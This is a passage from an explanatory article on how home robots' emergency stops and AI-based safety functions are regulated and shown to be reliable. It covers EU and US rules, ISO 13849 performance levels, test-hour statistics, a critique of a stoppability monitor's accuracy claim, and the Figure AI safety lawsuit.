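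There are good reasons to reject that claim. Unlike a washing machine, a chore robot can walk into a child or fall down the stairs, and the rules for radio equipment were hardly designed for those hazards. The draft revision of ISO 13482 also has an annex that links it to the Machinery Regulation, so the drafters evidently expected at least some service robots to count as machinery. Still, the text doesn't settle whether a chore robot does, and makers need a clear answer from the European Commission or the courts.

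According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), until harmonised standards are available, a maker has to base its risk assessment on current technical standards and also consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. A company that ignored the published experiments on falls and clamping might therefore struggle to defend itself after an accident.

### The AI Act's stop button

The EU's AI Act has the most direct legal requirement for a safe stop. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

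Article 14 no longer applies directly to machinery. In July 2026, the European Union adopted amendments that moved machinery to a list of products subject to only a few of the Act's articles, and Article 14 isn't one of them. The change had long been contentious and came at short notice, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standardisation.

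The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the part of the Act that contains Article 14, so they should again include a stop that reaches a safe state. EUROGIP points out that how well this works will depend on what the Commission writes. In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation's emergency stop rules apply in full from January 2027.

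The new requirements will cover only AI that the Act classes as high-risk. AI in a product is generally high-risk if it is a safety component, or is itself the product, and the product needs an independent check before it goes on sale. The amended Act counts AI as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. A learned policy that controls a strong robot arm seems to qualify as a safety component, but it would be high-risk only if the independent check is also compulsory.

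Legal protection is weaker if a home robot counts as a household appliance. The robot would then fall under the radio equipment rules, where the Act does apply directly. But under the July amendments, a product isn't high-risk if it needs an independent check only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. A strong home robot could therefore fall outside both the Machinery Regulation and Article 14. It would still have to be safe under general product law, which contains much less about stopping.

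### The United States

No American federal agency has to approve a home robot before it goes on sale. The main standard is UL 3300, which covers service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. Compliance is generally voluntary, though a retailer or insurer can require it. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can act against a dangerous product once it is on the market.

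### What a safety level means

Engineers grade the reliability of a safety function, such as an emergency stop, by level. Performance level d, from the standard ISO 13849-1, and safety integrity level 2, from IEC 61508, both mean fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours in continuous use. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to do its job, such as when a power switch sticks closed, even if nobody needed the switch to open that day.

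The level applies to one function and the parts that carry it out. A robot with a level d emergency stop can still have a learned policy that mistakes a child's hand for a dishcloth. A claim that a robot is "certified to level d" therefore means little unless the maker lists the functions the certificate covers.

The level a function needs depends on how badly the machine could hurt someone, how often people are near it and whether they could avoid the harm. On the chart in ISO 13849-1, serious injury and frequent exposure lead to level d if people have a good chance of avoiding the harm. If they don't, the function needs level e, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure per ten million hours. Level d may be enough for a warehouse where trained adults can step aside. A toddler beside a robot that can lift 70 kg can't easily do that, so a home with small children could well need level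 e for the most important functions.

Level d is achievable for an arm. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that a testing company had certified its fast, fence-free industrial arm, and that all the arm's safety features met level d. Level d is harder to reach on a walking robot, because the safety function has to include keeping the robot upright.

### Three million hours without a failure

A maker could try to prove level d simply by running robots and counting failures. If dangerous failures happen at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is

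e^(−λT)

Suppose the true rate is exactly one per million hours, which is just too high. The maker wants a test that such a robot would pass by luck no more than 5 percent of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives

T = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

With λ at one per million hours, T is about three million hours. For level e, it is 30 million.

A home robot that works four hours a day runs for 1,460 hours a year, so 1,000 robots would take about two years to reach three million hours. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. The robots also have to stay unchanged during the count, but makers often update their software. If monthly updates to the safety software restarted the count, the maker would need about 25,000 robots to reach three million hours between updates.

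Existing records fall far short of this. Agility's Digit robots had worked for more than 65,000 hours by September 2026. Even if no safety function had failed dangerously in that time, the record would show only that such failures happen less than about once every 22,000 hours. Someone would also have to test the functions regularly to find hidden failures.

Testing individual stops is much quicker. By the same reasoning, about 3,000 successful stops in a row show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one stop in 1,000 will fail. At one stop a minute, that takes 50 hours. But stops on a laboratory floor are weak evidence that the robot will stop safely on a loose rug, so the maker has to vary the floor, the load and the point in the robot's stride when the stop is triggered.

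### How makers show it instead

Makers calculate the failure rate from the parts, since nobody can wait millions of hours to measure it. Suppose tests on many copies of a power switch show that it fails dangerously once in 100 years of continuous use, or 876,000 hours. That is about 1.14 dangerous failures per million hours, slightly too many for level d. If the robot's self-tests detect 90 percent of these failures in time, about 0.11 per million hours remain undetected.

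The standards add design rules to this calculation, such as two separate channels and protection against causes that could disable both. Frequent self-tests make two channels far more effective. Suppose two switches fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours on average. If they go untested for a year, the chance that both have failed by the end is 0.7 percent. If they are tested every day, the chance that both have failed just before the next test is about one in 17 million.

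Both methods assume that a detected failure is harmless, because a factory machine can stop when it detects one. A walking robot that detects a broken knee motor still has to get down safely. Some self-tests are also a problem while the robot is standing, because opening the power switches to check them would make it collapse. The robot could run those tests while sitting on its charger.

The calculation also can't account for design mistakes. A watchdog wired to the wrong signal, as in the Toyota case, fails every time the same fault occurs, however reliable its components are. The standards therefore also regulate how engineers specify, write, review and test safety software.

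Makers test a stop by fault injection, which means causing faults on purpose. They can freeze the main computer, cut a wire, lower the battery voltage or send false joint readings, then check whether the robot reaches a safe state in time. For a home robot, these tests are most useful at awkward moments, such as halfway through a step or with a heavy dummy half lifted from a bed. Fault injection probably gives the most convincing evidence a maker can offer that the robot handles a particular fault safely, but it doesn't cover faults that nobody thought of.

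### Is 99 percent accuracy enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that their stoppability monitor satisfies safety integrity level 2 if it detects more than 99 percent of the states from which the robot can't stop safely. They probably base this on a second scale in IEC 61508, for safety functions needed no more than once a year. On that scale, level 2 means that the function fails fewer than one in 100 times it is needed.

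A monitor that constantly checks a moving robot belongs on the continuous scale, where the limit is one dangerous failure per million hours.

Accuracy per state doesn't translate directly into failures per hour, because it leaves out how often the robot gets into trouble. Suppose the robot would spend 10 percent of its time in states from which it can't stop safely. The monitor misses 1 percent of these, and the robot avoids all the others. A missed state does harm only if the robot has to stop at that moment, so the number of failed stops per hour is

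stops needed per hour × 0.1 × 0.01

For a robot that works four hours a day, this gives:

| How often the robot has to stop | Failed stops per million hours |
|---|---|
| Once a year | 0.7 |
| Once in 100 hours | 10 |
| 1.4 times a day | 360 |

With the same 99 percent accuracy, a robot that rarely has to stop stays within the limit, but one with as many false stops as the household in the earlier example exceeds it by a factor of 360. Reducing false stops would therefore make the second robot safer without any change to the monitor.

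An average also doesn't show where the misses occur. If they all come from one movement, such as reaching into a low oven, the monitor could fail nearly every time the robot cooks. The monitor reached 99 percent only in simulation, not on the physical robot.

Showing with 95 percent confidence that a monitor catches at least 99 percent of unstoppable states requires testing it on 299 independent ones with no misses. The five runs on the physical robot contain far fewer. Sun and colleagues' result is a promising measure of how well a monitor predicts failed stops, but it doesn't establish a safety level.

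### AI inside a safety function

The usual failure calculations work for switches and simple circuits because engineers know how these fail. There is no comparable list of faults for a neural network that detects people, and it can miss a child under a blanket even when its hardware is working perfectly.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 sets requirements for AI in safety functions. It is a technical specification, which has less standing than a full international standard. It builds on ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that classifies an AI system by how much it influences safety and how far existing safety methods can show that it works.

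This approach gives makers of home robots a reason to keep AI out of the safety function wherever possible. A learned policy that folds laundry needs much less proof if a separate controller limits the robot's speed and force and the policy can't interfere with that controller. Far more proof is needed for a network that detects whether a person is in the way, because the robot may fail to stop when the network is wrong. The maker would have to justify the network's training data, test it in conditions like those in real homes and monitor it in use.

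Classifying the AI doesn't produce a failure rate, however. To estimate one, a maker still needs to know how often the network misses people in homes, and whether it misses the same person again a moment later. A simple backup, such as a bumper that stops the robot on contact, makes safety depend less on the network detecting people.

### A lawsuit over safety at Figure AI

A lawsuit against the American humanoid maker Figure AI shows why outsiders care about certificates. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that Figure fired him days after he warned executives about the dangers of its robots.

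Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post about the complaint, reports Gruendel's allegation that Figure dropped a certification for the emergency stop. The law firm DDG writes that Gruendel had recommended keeping a certified emergency stop and objected in writing when the company ended its certification efforts. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door.

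Figure denies the allegations. According to Thubron's *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, the company says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Press coverage appears to end with the filing of the case, so its current state is unclear, and the allegations should not be taken as proven.

A customer can't tell from the outside whether a robot's emergency stop is as reliable as its maker says. A certificate from an independent testing company would help, as long as it lists the robot model, the software version, the functions tested and the reliability level each one reached. It should also describe the state the robot ends up in, because a highly reliable power cut can still make the robot drop a person it is holding.
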